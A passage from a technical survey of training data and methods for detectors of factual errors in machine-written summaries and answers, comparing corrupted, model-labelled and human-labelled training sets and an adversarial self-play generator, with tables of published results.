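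A sentence in FRANK can have several errors, and a detector gets credit for all of them if it flags the summary because of one. The real miss rate for coreference errors could therefore be higher than 67.9%. The error types are also uncertain, because even when all three annotators agreed that a sentence was false, they agreed only moderately on the type of error (kappa = 0.39). Some apparent misses may be annotation mistakes. Qiu and colleagues checked 50 summaries that AMRFact had passed but that were labeled inconsistent in another benchmark, and attributed 30 of the cases to mistakes by the annotators.

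### Recall by error type

Miss rates by type show how the same detector can do well on one set of summaries and badly on another. Suppose a set has *N* inconsistent summaries with one error each. If a share *s*ₜ of the errors are of type *t* and the detector misses a share *m*ₜ of these, it finds *N* *s*ₜ(1 − *m*ₜ) of them. Adding up the types and dividing by *N* gives the recall *R*:

*R* = Σₜ *s*ₜ(1 − *m*ₜ) = 1 − Σₜ *s*ₜ*m*ₜ

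The next table applies MFMA's miss rates to two invented sets of 100 errors. The first is mostly additions and wrong names, as one might expect in one-sentence summaries. The second is mostly coreference and discourse link errors, as in longer summaries built from copied phrases.

| Error type | Miss rate (%) | Errors in one-sentence summaries | Expected misses | Errors in stitched summaries | Expected misses |
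|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-article | 9.6 | 50 | 4.8 | 10 | 1.0 |
| Entity | 20.6 | 30 | 6.2 | 20 | 4.1 |
| Relation | 21.9 | 10 | 2.2 | 5 | 1.1 |
| Circumstance | 20.0 | 10 | 2.0 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Coreference | 67.9 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 27.2 |
| Discourse link | 66.7 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 13.3 |
| Total | | 100 | 15.2 | 100 | 47.7 |

Recall is 84.8% on the one-sentence summaries and 52.3% on the stitched ones. If the same detector passed 80% of the consistent summaries in each set, its balanced accuracy would be 82.4% on the first and 66.2% on the second.

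The formula also shows which improvements are worthwhile. On the stitched summaries, a detector that caught every entity error would gain only 4.1 points of recall, while halving the misses on coreference errors would add 13.6. A held-out test made of swapped names would show only the first improvement.

The calculation makes the doubtful assumption that each error type has the same miss rate everywhere. MFMA seems to do well on out-of-article errors in FRANK, but Luo and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of only 53.6% on XSumFaith, where such errors dominate. Recall excludes false alarms, which lower balanced accuracy, and an invented detail may be easier to miss in one summariser's output than in another's.

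### Is synthesis intractable?

Luo and colleagues concluded that errors like these are intractable to synthesise. Researchers can examine what a detector misses and add a rule or an instruction for a language model. Luo and colleagues call this strategy "accident-and-patch" and argue that it would not scale, because summarisers' errors are too varied and each patch takes human effort. They add that some types, such as discourse errors, are hard even to define.

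Their evidence supports only the weaker claim that two existing detectors often miss two types of error. It does not include a failed attempt to synthesise those types. The summarisers in FRANK also date from 2020 or earlier, and newer ones may make a different mix of errors.

Synthetic training may not explain all of the misses. SummaC-Conv missed the same share of coreference errors as MFMA, although its inference model was trained on sentences written by people. SummaC-Conv compares individual sentences, so the name that a pronoun refers to may be in a sentence outside the comparison. FactFT, a detector that Luo and colleagues trained on human-labelled summaries, still missed 51.9% of the coreference errors and 47.6% of the discourse link errors. These errors seem hard to detect even after training on natural examples.

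Other researchers had already synthesised errors close to both types. Takatsuka, Kobayashi and Hayashi had included fused statements in SumPhrase's training data in 2022, although Luo and colleagues wrote that no current method created discourse errors this way. Training on the fusions alone had worked well on FactCC's test sentences, but that result covers all error types together. Also in 2022, Goyal, Li and Durrett had deleted first mentions, much as the summariser did with Mr Gordon, and their detector found most of the unintroduced characters.

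AMRFact's graph edits also produce discourse link errors, but not coreference errors. Qiu and colleagues split the reference summaries into single sentences before editing them, so their method cannot separate a pronoun from a name in an earlier sentence. It also changes the link between two events in the same sentence, whereas the summary about Townsend joined events from different parts of the article.

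## Training on real summaries, labelled by people or by a larger model, 2023 to 2025

Researchers can collect summaries that real systems write and label each one consistent or inconsistent, instead of imitating the systems' errors. The errors are then natural and include types that nobody thought to program, but a person or a model has to find them. Luo and colleagues, who thought some errors could not practically be synthesised, used human labels. Others used a large language model, which can label far more summaries than people can.

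### TrueTeacher

Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023), in *TrueTeacher*, used a very large model as a teacher and trained a smaller one, the student, on its labels. They objected to corruption for much the same reasons as earlier critics. Their method has four steps:

1. They fine-tuned five sizes of the language model T5 on XSum, to get summarisers of different quality.
2. Each summariser wrote summaries of articles from CNN/DailyMail.
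3. The teacher, FLAN-PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, read each article with each summary and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the summary could be inferred from the article.
4. The student, a T5 model with 11 billion parameters, learned to predict the teacher's answers.

The method needs no reference summaries for the articles, so it works on any collection of documents. It produced about 1.4 million labelled summaries.

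| Summariser | Summaries | Labelled inconsistent (%) |
|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 278,141 | 68 |
| T5-base | 279,657 | 42 |
| T5-large | 277,667 | 30 |
| T5-3B | 274,759 | 17 |
| T5-11B | 273,238 | 14 |

The two smallest models wrote 65% of the inconsistent summaries. Most of the errors are therefore natural, but typical of weak summarisers.

One article describes a fire engine that sank into a waterlogged sinkhole in a part of Los Angeles where flooding had been reported. A summariser wrote that a firefighter "has rescued a truck that sank in Los Angeles, causing extensive flooding." This reverses cause and effect, a discourse link error that occurred without deliberate corruption. Falsesum's deliberately corrupted summary of the same article was "Los Angeles firetruck nearly swallowed by water", which is arguably true.

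Gekhman and colleagues measured performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random consistent summary above a random inconsistent one. Guessing gives 50%. On five sets of human-labelled summaries from the TRUE benchmark, T5-11B averaged 82.7% after training on ANLI, an inference dataset with human-written claims. Adding the TrueTeacher data raised the average to 87.8%, above the teacher's 84.9%. T5-11B is about fifty times smaller than the teacher, but it was trained for this one task and on this kind of text.

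People still contributed some labels. Gekhman and colleagues used 1,431 human-labelled examples from FactCC's validation and test data to choose the teacher's prompt and the best version of the student. The teacher, FLAN-PaLM, had also been trained on inference datasets.

### The same number of examples from each method

Gekhman and colleagues compared TrueTeacher with corruption by training T5-11B on five datasets, four of which use corruption. From each dataset they took 100,000 examples based on CNN/DailyMail articles, half of them consistent, and trained the model on these examples alone and mixed with ANLI. In FactEdit, one of the four corruption datasets, a model fills gaps in reference summaries with its less probable guesses. The table gives average ROC-AUC on three tests with CNN/DailyMail articles and three with XSum articles.

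| Training set | CNN/DailyMail, alone (%) | CNN/DailyMail, with ANLI (%) | XSum, alone (%) | XSum, with ANLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81.1 | – | 85.0 |
| FactEdit | 80.7 | 83.0 | 66.2 | 74.0 |
| DocNLI | 81.7 | 80.6 | 81.1 | 82.0 |
| FactCC | 81.2 | 84.2 | 65.1 | 81.3 |
| Falsesum | 87.2 | 87.8 | 69.7 | 75.4 |
| TrueTeacher | 86.2 | 87.9 | 85.7 | 86.0 |

On CNN/DailyMail, the real summaries in TrueTeacher had no advantage over Falsesum, the best of the corrupted sets. The two were level when mixed with ANLI, and Falsesum was a point ahead without it. They differed on XSum, where adding any of the corrupted sets to ANLI made the detector worse, by almost ten points for Falsesum. Adding TrueTeacher improved it, but by only one point.

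Gekhman and colleagues treat the XSum tests as a new domain and attribute TrueTeacher's result to the variety of real summaries. But their summarisers were trained on XSum, so they summarised CNN/DailyMail articles in XSum's style. The summaries in the XSum tests also come from models trained on XSum. Only the articles were therefore new to TrueTeacher, whereas the corrupted sets were built from CNN/DailyMail text alone. A fairer test would use summarisers trained on a third dataset.

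### Better labels or better summaries?

TrueTeacher differs from Falsesum in both its summaries and the accuracy of its labels. To separate the effects of the two, Gekhman and colleagues had FLAN-PaLM relabel the Falsesum examples. They also randomly flipped an extra 5.5% of TrueTeacher's labels to match the 83.5% label accuracy they estimated for Falsesum. The table gives average ROC-AUC on TRUE for a large and a small student, both also trained on ANLI.

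| Summaries | Labels | T5-11B (%) | T5-base (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsesum | Falsesum | 80.8 | 73.5 |
| Falsesum | FLAN-PaLM | 85.3 | 78.9 |
| Real | FLAN-PaLM, some flipped | 85.5 | 79.1 |
| Real | FLAN-PaLM | 86.4 | 81.9 |

Relabelling alone closed 80% of the gap for the large student and 64% for the small one. Much of Falsesum's weakness therefore came from its labels, which a large model can correct after the summaries have been corrupted.

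Keeping real summaries but flipping some of their labels at random made the detector only slightly worse. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that summaries and labels matter about equally, but random flips are probably less harmful than Falsesum's mistakes. When a summary that Falsesum meant to be false turns out to be true, the detector learns to reject a particular kind of good sentence, whereas random mistakes partly cancel out. The experiment may therefore overstate the value of real summaries.

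### How often the teacher is wrong

After an earlier attempt with crowd workers had produced very poor ratings, ten researchers with experience of the task checked 100 of the teacher's labels, 50 "consistent" and 50 "inconsistent". They found 89 of the labels correct. Of the 11 wrong labels, 10 were "consistent" labels on summaries that contained an error.

A student trained on these labels learns to accept some of the errors that the teacher misses, and more data from the same teacher won't correct this. Each time FLAN-PaLM labelled a summary consistent, Gekhman and colleagues asked it whether it was sure, and discarded the example if it answered "No". This removed 15% of the data and, by their estimate, raised label accuracy by about five points, but the student scored 86.0% with filtering and 86.4% without it. They suggest that the labels were already good enough and that the student tolerates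 some noise. Another possible reason is that the errors left after filtering are ones the teacher misses even when asked again.

Human labels also contain errors. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, had four language models relabel 160 XSum summaries from the dataset of Maynez and colleagues. The models' combined label differed from the original in 63 cases. Two of the researchers then judged these 63 summaries and found the original label wrong in 27, or 16.9% of the 160. They did not recheck cases where the models agreed with the original label, so the true error rate could be higher.

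In the other 36 disputed cases, the models were wrong. Labels from these models would have contained more mistakes than the human labels (22.5%, compared with 16.9%). Two of the four models were small, and a stronger teacher might do better. Still, the result suggests that TrueTeacher's 89% may not hold elsewhere, especially for summaries as loosely worded as XSum's.

Bad labels also affect detectors trained on them. Nahum and colleagues discarded or reversed training labels that contradicted the models' high-confidence predictions in this and three other datasets. This improved the detectors' ROC-AUC by up to 4%.

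### Other languages

Methods such as Falsesum need a program that extracts who did what from a sentence, and few languages have one. A multilingual teacher avoids this requirement. Gekhman and colleagues trained one multilingual summariser, used it to summarise WikiLingua how-to articles in English, French, Spanish and German, and labelled the summaries with the same teacher. They tested the student on 3,150 human-rated summaries in 45 languages.

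| Training data | ROC-AUC over all summaries (%) | Languages improved |
|---|---|---|
| Inference datasets only | 71.6 | – |
| Plus 100,000 English summaries | 73.8 | 32 of 45 |
| Plus 100,000 summaries in four languages | 75.3 | 35 of 45 |

Most of the languages that improved were absent from the new training data. The results for individual languages are unreliable because each has only 70 test summaries. Igbo's score rose from 62.2% to 75.7%, for example, while Russian's fell from 88.8% to 81.2%.

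### FactFT

Luo and colleagues trained their detector, FactFT, on summaries that people had labelled. The usual worry about a few thousand examples is that a large model will memorise them. They therefore started from DeBERTa, a model with 0.9 billion parameters already trained on the inference dataset MNLI, and changed very little of it. Their technique, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix *W* as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

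*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* is 1,000 by 1,000, it has a million weights, but training adjusts only the 16,000 in *B* (1,000 by 8) and *A* (8 by 1,000). In FactFT, the trainable weights amount to 0.14% of the model, and training fits on one consumer graphics card.

The labels came from the validation sets of the SummaC benchmark. Luo and colleagues removed every summary whose article also appears in a test set, which left 2,857. They also shortened each article to the sentences most similar to the summary, with two sentences of context on either side. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent. The last two columns show variants of FactFT, one trained on FactCC's corrupted sentences instead of the labelled summaries and one trained without the collection it is tested on.

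| Test set | FactCC | MFMA | ChatGPT, reasoning step by step | SummaC-Conv | FactFT | FactFT, corrupted sentences | FactFT, other collections only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoGenSumm | 63.1 | 64.6 | 74.3 | 64.7 | 82.3 | 78.0 | 77.4 |
| FactCC | 75.9 | 84.5 | 79.5 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 89.3 | 89.1 |
| FRANK | 59.4 | 81.3 | 82.6 | 81.6 | 87.1 | 78.2 | 86.8 |
| SummEval | 60.1 | 75.5 | 83.3 | 81.7 | 85.7 | 74.2 | 85.6 |
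| Polytope | 61.0 | 58.0 | 61.4 | 62.7 | 51.0 | 60.9 | 57.9 |
| XSumFaith | 57.6 | 53.6 | 63.1 | 66.4 | 57.7 | 66.0 | 63.1 |
| Average | 62.9 | 69.6 | 74.0 | 74.4 | 75.8 | 74.4 | 76.7 |

FactFT beats the original FactCC by 12.9 points, but most of that gain comes from the newer model and training method. The same DeBERTa trained on FactCC's swaps and negations scores 74.4%, 1.4 points below FactFT. Human labels helped most on SummEval and FRANK, where they added 11.5 and 8.9 points. On Polytope and XSumFaith, training on the corrupted sentences gave better results.

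FactFT's training and test summaries come from the same collections, with the same summarisers and annotators, which could inflate its scores. When Luo and colleagues left the collection being tested out of training, the score for CoGenSumm fell by 4.9 points, but the average rose slightly. They attribute the rise to model selection, which in this experiment used validation examples from the collection being tested. The overlap therefore matters less than one might expect, although all six collections still consist of news summaries from the same two sources.

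FactFT's classifications on Polytope are close to chance, and it rejected nearly every summary. Only about 12 of its training examples were Polytope summaries labelled consistent, and Polytope's annotators, unlike those of the other collections, counted omissions as errors. FactFT still ranks Polytope summaries somewhat better than chance, with a ROC-AUC of 66.8%, so its cutoff is part of the problem. Its training data also included only about three consistent examples from XSumFaith.

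In *USB*, Krishna, Gupta and colleagues (2023) found a much larger advantage for human labels. They treated the introductions of Wikipedia articles as summaries and paid workers to remove or correct whatever the rest of the article did not support. They used the original sentences as inconsistent examples and the edited ones as consistent examples. A detector trained on these had a ROC-AUC of 95.1%, compared with 74.6% for one trained on FactEdit's kind of corruption and 68.9% for one trained on FactCC's. With 5% of the human data, from about 38 articles, it still reached 90.4%.

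However, people wrote the "errors" in these introductions, and most are facts that the article does not repeat. The human-labelled training data contained this same kind of error, which was mostly missing from the corrupted data. The experiment therefore confirms that matching training data to the test helps, but it provides little evidence about the errors that summarisers make.

### Summaries with the errors marked

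Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, built a dataset that shows where the errors are in each summary, which a label for the whole summary does not. Four language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters summarised news articles from CNN/DailyMail and XSum and chats from SAMSum. GPT-4o then listed the phrases in each summary that the source did not support. It listed at least one phrase for 47,678 of the 111,897 summaries.

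Huang and colleagues used the data to improve summarisers, not to train a detector. In their most stable method, the loss for a marked token to which the summariser gives probability *p* is −log(1 − *p*), so training makes that token less likely. They gave three reasons for not using synthetic negatives:

- People now tend to prefer language models' summaries to reference summaries, so corrupted references start from text of doubtful quality.
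- Synthetic errors often fail to match real ones, which also vary from one domain to another.
- Earlier methods of training on false summaries ignored which phrases were wrong.

The first reason is the strongest, and it applies to any method that treats reference summaries as good examples. For the second, they cite Goyal and Durrett, whose evidence concerns summarisers from 2021 and earlier. They ran no comparison themselves with training on synthetic negatives. The third is a fault of the training methods, not of corruption, since a program that inserts an error can record exactly where it is.

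Nobody checked GPT-4o's marks against human judgement, and Huang and colleagues call the reliability of the marks an open question. The improved summarisers scored higher, but one of the main measures was itself based on GPT-4o, so it would miss any type of error that GPT-4o had also failed to mark for training. AlignScore, a separate detector, also scored the improved summarisers higher in most cases, which is better evidence that the marks are useful.

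### The price of natural errors

As summarisers improve, errors become harder to collect. GPT-4o found unsupported phrases in 64% of CNN/DailyMail summaries by the smallest of the four models, Llama 3.2 1B, but in 17% of those by the largest, Llama 3.1 8B. If a share *e* of summaries is inconsistent, finding *n* errors takes about *n*/*e* labels. The next table uses this formula to estimate the cost of finding 1,000 errors at $1.80 per reliable label, which is what Falke and colleagues paid in 2019. The last summariser in the table is hypothetical.

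| Summariser | Inconsistent (%) | Labels needed | Cost of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 68 | 1,500 | $2,600 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17 | 5,800 | $10,400 |
| Strong summariser | 2 | 50,000 | $90,000 |

Nahum and colleagues estimate that labels from language models are 100 to 1,000 times cheaper than human ones, which would reduce the last figure to between $90 and $900. But wrong labels do more damage when few summaries contain errors. The check of TrueTeacher's labels, adjusted for the make-up of the full dataset, implies that the teacher catches about 72% of inconsistent summaries and wrongly flags about 1.3% of consistent ones. If 1,000 of 50,000 summaries were inconsistent, it would flag about 720 of those and about 640 consistent ones, so almost half of the summaries labelled inconsistent would be mislabelled. The 1.3% is based on a single mistake among the checked labels,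 so the real rate could be much lower or higher.

Weak summarisers, which Gekhman and colleagues used, make plenty of errors, but perhaps not the same ones as the strong summariser that a user wants to check. Labels become outdated for the same reason, and all of FactFT's are for output from summarisers dating from 2020 or earlier. Older labels can still be useful, since the detector that Goyal and Durrett trained on 2,000 labelled XSum summaries did well on newer systems. When a model does the labelling, researchers can also repeat the whole process for each new generation of summarisers, if they have enough computing power.

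Corruption avoids the search for errors altogether. Kryściński and colleagues had defended it in 2019 as a way to produce large volumes of data at almost no extra cost. The comparison now looks like this:

| | People label real summaries | A model labels real summaries | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | About $3 per article in USB | 100 to 1,000 times less than people | Almost nothing for rules; more for a trained generator |
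| Correct labels | 83% or less in the XSum sample | 89% in TrueTeacher's sample | 86% for Falsesum's intrinsic negatives |
| Position of the error | Extra work for the annotator | Marked by GPT-4o, but unchecked | Recorded; correct in 94% of Falsesum's intrinsic negatives |
| Type of error | Whatever the summariser produces | Whatever the summariser produces | Chosen in advance |

The label figures come from different kinds of text, so small differences between them mean little. But they weaken the claim that corruption provides known labels, because when Utama and colleagues checked their intrinsic negatives by hand, the intended labels were wrong about as often as TrueTeacher's.

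The control that deliberate corruption gives over the type of error is harder to replace. FRANK's test set seems to have about 21 summaries with discourse link errors among 1,575. At that rate, collecting 1,000 of them would mean labelling 75,000 summaries, which would cost $135,000 if people did it. A program that fuses sentences or reverses causes can produce 1,000 in minutes, and a large model can then remove any that happen to be true.

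## Negatives written by large language models and by generators trained against the detector, 2024 to 2026

Word swaps, gap-filling models and graph edits all corrupt the summary. From 2024, researchers used large language models to write the training examples, often corrupting the document instead. They also widened the task. Language models now answer questions and describe search results as well as summarising, so the newer detectors judge a claim against a document. A claim can be any sentence, including one from a summary, or a short answer.

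### MiniCheck

In *MiniCheck* (2024), Tang, Laban and Durrett argued that entity swaps and negations imitate the mistakes of older summarisers, so a detector trained on them may miss the new errors of large language models. They instead trained two general abilities, checking every fact in a claim and combining evidence from several sentences.

Their first method starts from about 400 claims that people wrote for Wikipedia:

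1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a news-style passage that includes all of these sentences, so the passage supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another passage without one of the sentences. One fact, and therefore the whole claim, should now lack support.

According to one claim, more than 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at Tijuana Stadium, which holds 3,000 people. The full passage gives the capacity indirectly, as double the 1,500 people the stadium held before a renovation.

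| Left out of the passage | "More than 5,000 were staying there" | "The stadium holds 3,000" | Whole claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| The renovation | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| The number of migrants | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |

All three claims occur with both labels, so a detector cannot learn the label from the claim alone, whereas it could for much of the data from FactCC and Falsesum. The passages might still contain traces of the damage, but their length is a weak clue to the label, with a median of 182 words for supporting passages and 171 for the others.

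The second method uses about 300 real news articles. GPT-4 summarises each third of an article in one short sentence. A program then deletes one sentence at a time from that third, and GPT-4 judges which facts in the summary the remaining text still supports. Each method produced 7,000 examples.

Removing a sentence from a passage often leaves the claim supported. In the first method, GPT-4 classified 53% of the shortened passages as still supporting the claim, and Tang, Laban and Durrett discarded them. They then checked 40 finished examples from each method by hand and found 80% and 78% of the labels correct. Both figures are lower than the 86% for Falsesum's intrinsic negatives, although some of the disputed cases were matters of opinion. In one, the claim was that a woman lived with a man in the village of Spean Bridge and later married him there. In the passage, the couple are in the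 village only after the wedding.

### LLM-AggreFact

To test MiniCheck on natural errors, Tang, Laban and Durrett combined ten human-labelled datasets into a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact. Four contain summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, XSum articles, interviews and council meetings. The others contain mostly answers from language models and search engines. The researchers excluded SummEdits and HaluEval because their errors were deliberately generated with a language model. Later versions add RAGTruth, a set of answers, summaries and descriptions that language models wrote from supplied documents.

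The best version of MiniCheck has 770 million parameters and was trained on the 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 examples from the inference dataset ANLI. The table gives balanced accuracy with one fixed threshold for all datasets. The summary column gives the average score on the four summary datasets.

| Detector | All ten datasets (%) | Summaries (%) | Cost of about 13,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
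| AlignScore | 70.4 | 66.4 | $0.20 |
| MiniCheck | 74.7 | 73.8 | $0.24 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 75.3 | 73.6 | $107 |

MiniCheck matched GPT-4 at less than 1/400 of the cost. It scored 74.3% on the XSum summaries, while AMRFact scored 64.1% on a test set of the same size from the same benchmark. A likely reason for the difference is that removing evidence produces extrinsic errors, the most common kind in XSum summaries.

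Without the synthetic examples, the same model averaged 59.9%, which is 14.8 points lower. Much of this gap comes from the fixed threshold. When the researchers tuned the threshold for each dataset, the model scored 69.1% without the synthetic examples and 75.1% with them. The synthetic data therefore improved the detector's ability to tell good claims from bad ones by about six points, and the rest of the gain came mainly from moving its scores to the correct side of the fixed threshold.

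The researchers also tried a simpler method of having GPT-4 put errors directly into summary sentences. A detector trained on these sentences did worse than chance on new examples from the first MiniCheck method. Since those examples are also synthetic, the result doesn't show how the detector would do on natural errors.

### Claims built from linked facts

In *FactCG*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) compared MiniCheck's synthetic claims with real ones. They had GPT-4o turn each document into a graph that links two people, places or things if the document states a relation between them. They then counted how many of these links a reader must follow to verify each claim.

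| Relations to follow | Real summaries (%) | MiniCheck's second method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.7 | 71.0 |
| 2 | 36.6 | 22.6 |
| 3 | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| 4 or more | 5.4 | 1.1 |

The real claims were more complex, although the count covers only supported claims, because an unsupported one may have no path in the graph. To make harder training examples, Lei and colleagues chose chains of three or four relations and had GPT-4o write a claim covering the whole chain. To make the negative, GPT-4o removed one of the relations from the document.

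Suppose an article says that the council owns the pool, the Marlow Seals train there, and Ana Reed coaches the Seals. The claim is "Ana Reed coaches a club that trains at a council-owned pool." If GPT-4o removes the statement that the Seals train at the pool, every name is still in the article, but nothing connects Reed with the pool. A detector that only checks for matching names would accept the claim.

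The label follows from the construction, so no model has to judge the finished example. Lei and colleagues consider this an advantage, since the detector does not learn a labelling model's mistakes. But an example gets the wrong label whenever the article also supports the relation in a passage that GPT-4o missed. MiniCheck's 53% suggests that this could happen often.

Lei and colleagues made 2,068 examples this way and another 14,646 from question-answering datasets, and added them to MiniCheck's training data. With thresholds tuned for each dataset, their detector, FactCG, averaged 77.2% on LLM-AggreFact. GPT-4o scored 75.9%, and a MiniCheck built on the same pretrained model scored 74.1%. On the four summary datasets, FactCG and GPT-4o both averaged 74.0%, so FactCG's lead over GPT-4o came entirely from other kinds of text. The new examples seemed to help most on CNN/DailyMail summaries,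 where the score fell ten points without them. But that test set has only about 56 inconsistent summaries, and Lei and colleagues ran each experiment once.

They also tested whether the detectors combine evidence. They took supported claims from Wikipedia that need at least two sentences of evidence and deleted one of the necessary sentences, so a detector that had accepted the claim should now reject it. FactCG rejected 44.8% of the claims it had originally accepted, and MiniCheck rejected 37.8%, even though both had been trained on documents with missing evidence.

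### A cleaned benchmark and ClearCheck

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined the benchmark's labels in *Verifying the Verifiers*. They sampled 1,749 claims from LLM-AggreFact and three other datasets, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. Four large language models judged every claim. The researchers then inspected 344 cases in which at least one model disagreed with the human label and gave reasons that passed three automatic checks. They found 117 mislabelled claims, which they corrected, and 159 ambiguous ones, which they removed.

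The changes were largest for CNN/DailyMail. Only 21 of the 47 summaries labelled unsupported remain in the cleaned set, so catching one more error now raises a detector's recall by almost five points. Cleaning may also favour large language models, because people checked only the labels for which such models gave a different answer. Seo and colleagues left the four models out of the ranking for this reason, but other models may give similar answers.

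The researchers measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. A 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck ranked second of nine models before cleaning and fifth afterwards, although its score rose from 73.4% to 81.2%.

MiniCheck did worst on claims that require several steps of reasoning, so Seo and colleagues built training data for these. A language model took a fact from a Wikipedia article, wrote a question about it and answered the question from another article. After several rounds, it combined the facts into one claim. To make negatives, the researchers removed some of the supporting articles or changed details in the claim. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model, ClearCheck, on 25,200 of these examples and 57,000 from ANLI. Llama 3.1 405B wrote the reasoning that ClearCheck was trained to imitate.

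The new data improved on training with ANLI alone by 7.5 points on CoverBench and 5.4 on HoVer, two datasets of complex claims, but by only 0.3 on the tasks from LLM-AggreFact.

### FaithLens

Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, created no new negatives. They took FactCG's 52,000 training examples, including those from MiniCheck and ANLI, and improved them. The reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.2 judged each example and wrote an explanation. Three filters then reduced the set to 28,000:

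- **Label:** DeepSeek's verdict must match the label in the dataset.
- **Explanation:** reading the explanation must make the correct label more probable for the model that they are about to train.
- **Variety:** when that model sees the example as a demonstration, it must become more confident of the correct label on at least half of a varied set of test cases.

Si and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate the filtered examples. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several outputs for the same input and training favours those with higher rewards. The reward has three parts, each worth 0 or 1:

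*R* = *R*label + *R*explanation + *R*format

The first part rewards a correct verdict and the last a correctly formatted answer. The middle part rewards the explanation if an untrained copy of Llama reaches the correct verdict after reading the document, the claim and the explanation. An output with the right verdict and format but a misleading explanation would score 2 out of 3. An explanation could pass the Llama test by simply stating the verdict, but when people compared 120 of FaithLens's explanations with GPT-4o's, they found FaithLens's more informative in 47% of cases and less informative in 12%.

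| Version | Macro-F1, average of 12 tasks (%) |
|---|---|
| Imitation of all 52,000 labels, without explanations | 79.1 |
| FaithLens without any filter | 81.2 |
| FaithLens without the label filter | 83.5 |
| FaithLens without reinforcement learning | 82.6 |
| FaithLens without the explanation reward | 85.7 |
| FaithLens | 86.4 |

As with AMRFact, filtering helped even though it left fewer examples. It was worth 5.2 points here.

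### Hallucination Self-Play

All these detectors learn from a fixed collection of errors. Once a detector can recognise them, further training on the same kind of error improves it little. In *Hallucination Self-Play* (July 2026), Yang, Liang and colleagues therefore trained the generator against the detector, so that the generator's errors became harder to detect as the detector improved.

The generator and the detector start as copies of the same small language model. Yang and colleagues first trained the detector on human-labelled examples from RAGTruth, so it had already seen natural errors. Each round then has four steps:

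1. The generator reads a question and some passages from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and writes a plausible but wrong answer.
2. The detector, which stays fixed for now, judges each answer ten times, with some randomness in its output. The generator learns from the resulting reward.
3. The improved generator, now fixed, writes new false answers. The researchers keep those that still earn a reward from the old detector, and add faithful answers by the original model.
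4. The detector learns to label this mixture, with a reward of 1 for each correct label and 0 for each mistake.

If *a* is the share of the ten attempts in which the detector catches the error, the basic reward for the generator is

*r* = 0 if *a* = 0

*r* = 1 − *a* if *a* > 0

| Detection rate *a* | Reward *r* |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 |

The generator gets the highest reward for errors that the detector usually misses but sometimes catches. It gets no reward for errors that the detector never catches, because these may be too hard to learn from or may not be errors.

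That second possibility is the main danger, since the easiest way to write a "false" answer that a good detector accepts is to write a true one. Yang and colleagues therefore test each answer. It passes if the correct answer from the dataset is missing, or if it contains a name that occurs in neither the question nor the passages. They also look for refusals and evasive answers, which avoid the correct answer without stating anything false. With *g* = 1 for an answer that passes at least one of the two tests and *g* = 0 otherwise, the complete reward is

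*R* = −1 if the answer is a refusal or evasive

*R* = *g* × *r* otherwise

One of their example questions is about the death date of the English chemist who discovered thallium independently of Claude-Auguste Lamy. That chemist, William Crookes, died in 1919.

| Generated answer | Result | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Crookes, who died in 1919 | Correct, so it fails both tests | 0 |
| Crookes, who died in 1905 | The correct year is missing | 0.8 if the detector catches it twice in ten attempts |
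| Crookes, a prominent English chemist | Evasive | −1 |

These tests work because each question has a known short answer. A summary has no such answer, so the method would need a different test to generate false summaries directly. The tests also reward wrong answers and invented names, but not the coreference and discourse link errors that earlier detectors missed in summaries.

### What happens without the checks or with a fixed generator

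Yang and colleagues removed the tests in turn, had each version of the generator write 500 answers, and checked ten of each 500 by hand.

| Version | Really false, of 10 | Answers with a positive reward, of 500 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| All checks | 9 | 91 | 0.288 |
| No penalty for evasive answers | 7 | 277 | 0.333 |
| No test of falsity | 0 | 500 | 1.000 |

Without the test of falsity, none of the ten answers was false, yet the generator earned an average reward of 1.000. With ten attempts, the formula allows at most 0.9, so this version may also have rewarded answers that the detector never flagged. In that case, the experiment removed two safeguards at once. With all checks in place, the true share of false answers could be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%, because the sample was only ten answers.

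To see whether training the generator mattered, Yang and colleagues repeated the process with a fixed generator and the same amount of detector training. They tested the detectors on the 11 LLM-AggreFact tasks in the cleaned benchmark. The last column averages the four summary tasks.

| Detector | All 11 tasks, macro-F1 (%) | Summaries, macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before self-play | 82.5 | 75.8 |
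| Fixed generator, round 1 | 83.3 | 75.2 |
| Fixed generator, round 2 | 73.6 | 60.5 |
| Evolving generator, round 1 | 83.8 | 78.6 |
| Evolving generator, round 2 | 84.4 | 78.6 |

In the first round, the two generators were almost equally useful overall. In the second, the fixed generator made the detector much worse than it was at the start, probably because the detector had begun to rely on patterns in that generator's errors that natural errors don't share. On summaries, the evolving generator improved the detector by almost three points in the first round and brought no gain in the second.

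RAGTruth allows a separate look at summaries with a larger detector, of 7 billion parameters. The table gives F1 for finding texts with errors.

| Detector | Question answering (%) | Summaries (%) | Descriptions of data (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of its own best reasoning | 68.0 | 65.8 | 68.5 | 67.4 |
| Plus reinforcement learning on human labels | 69.7 | 68.5 | 72.2 | 70.1 |
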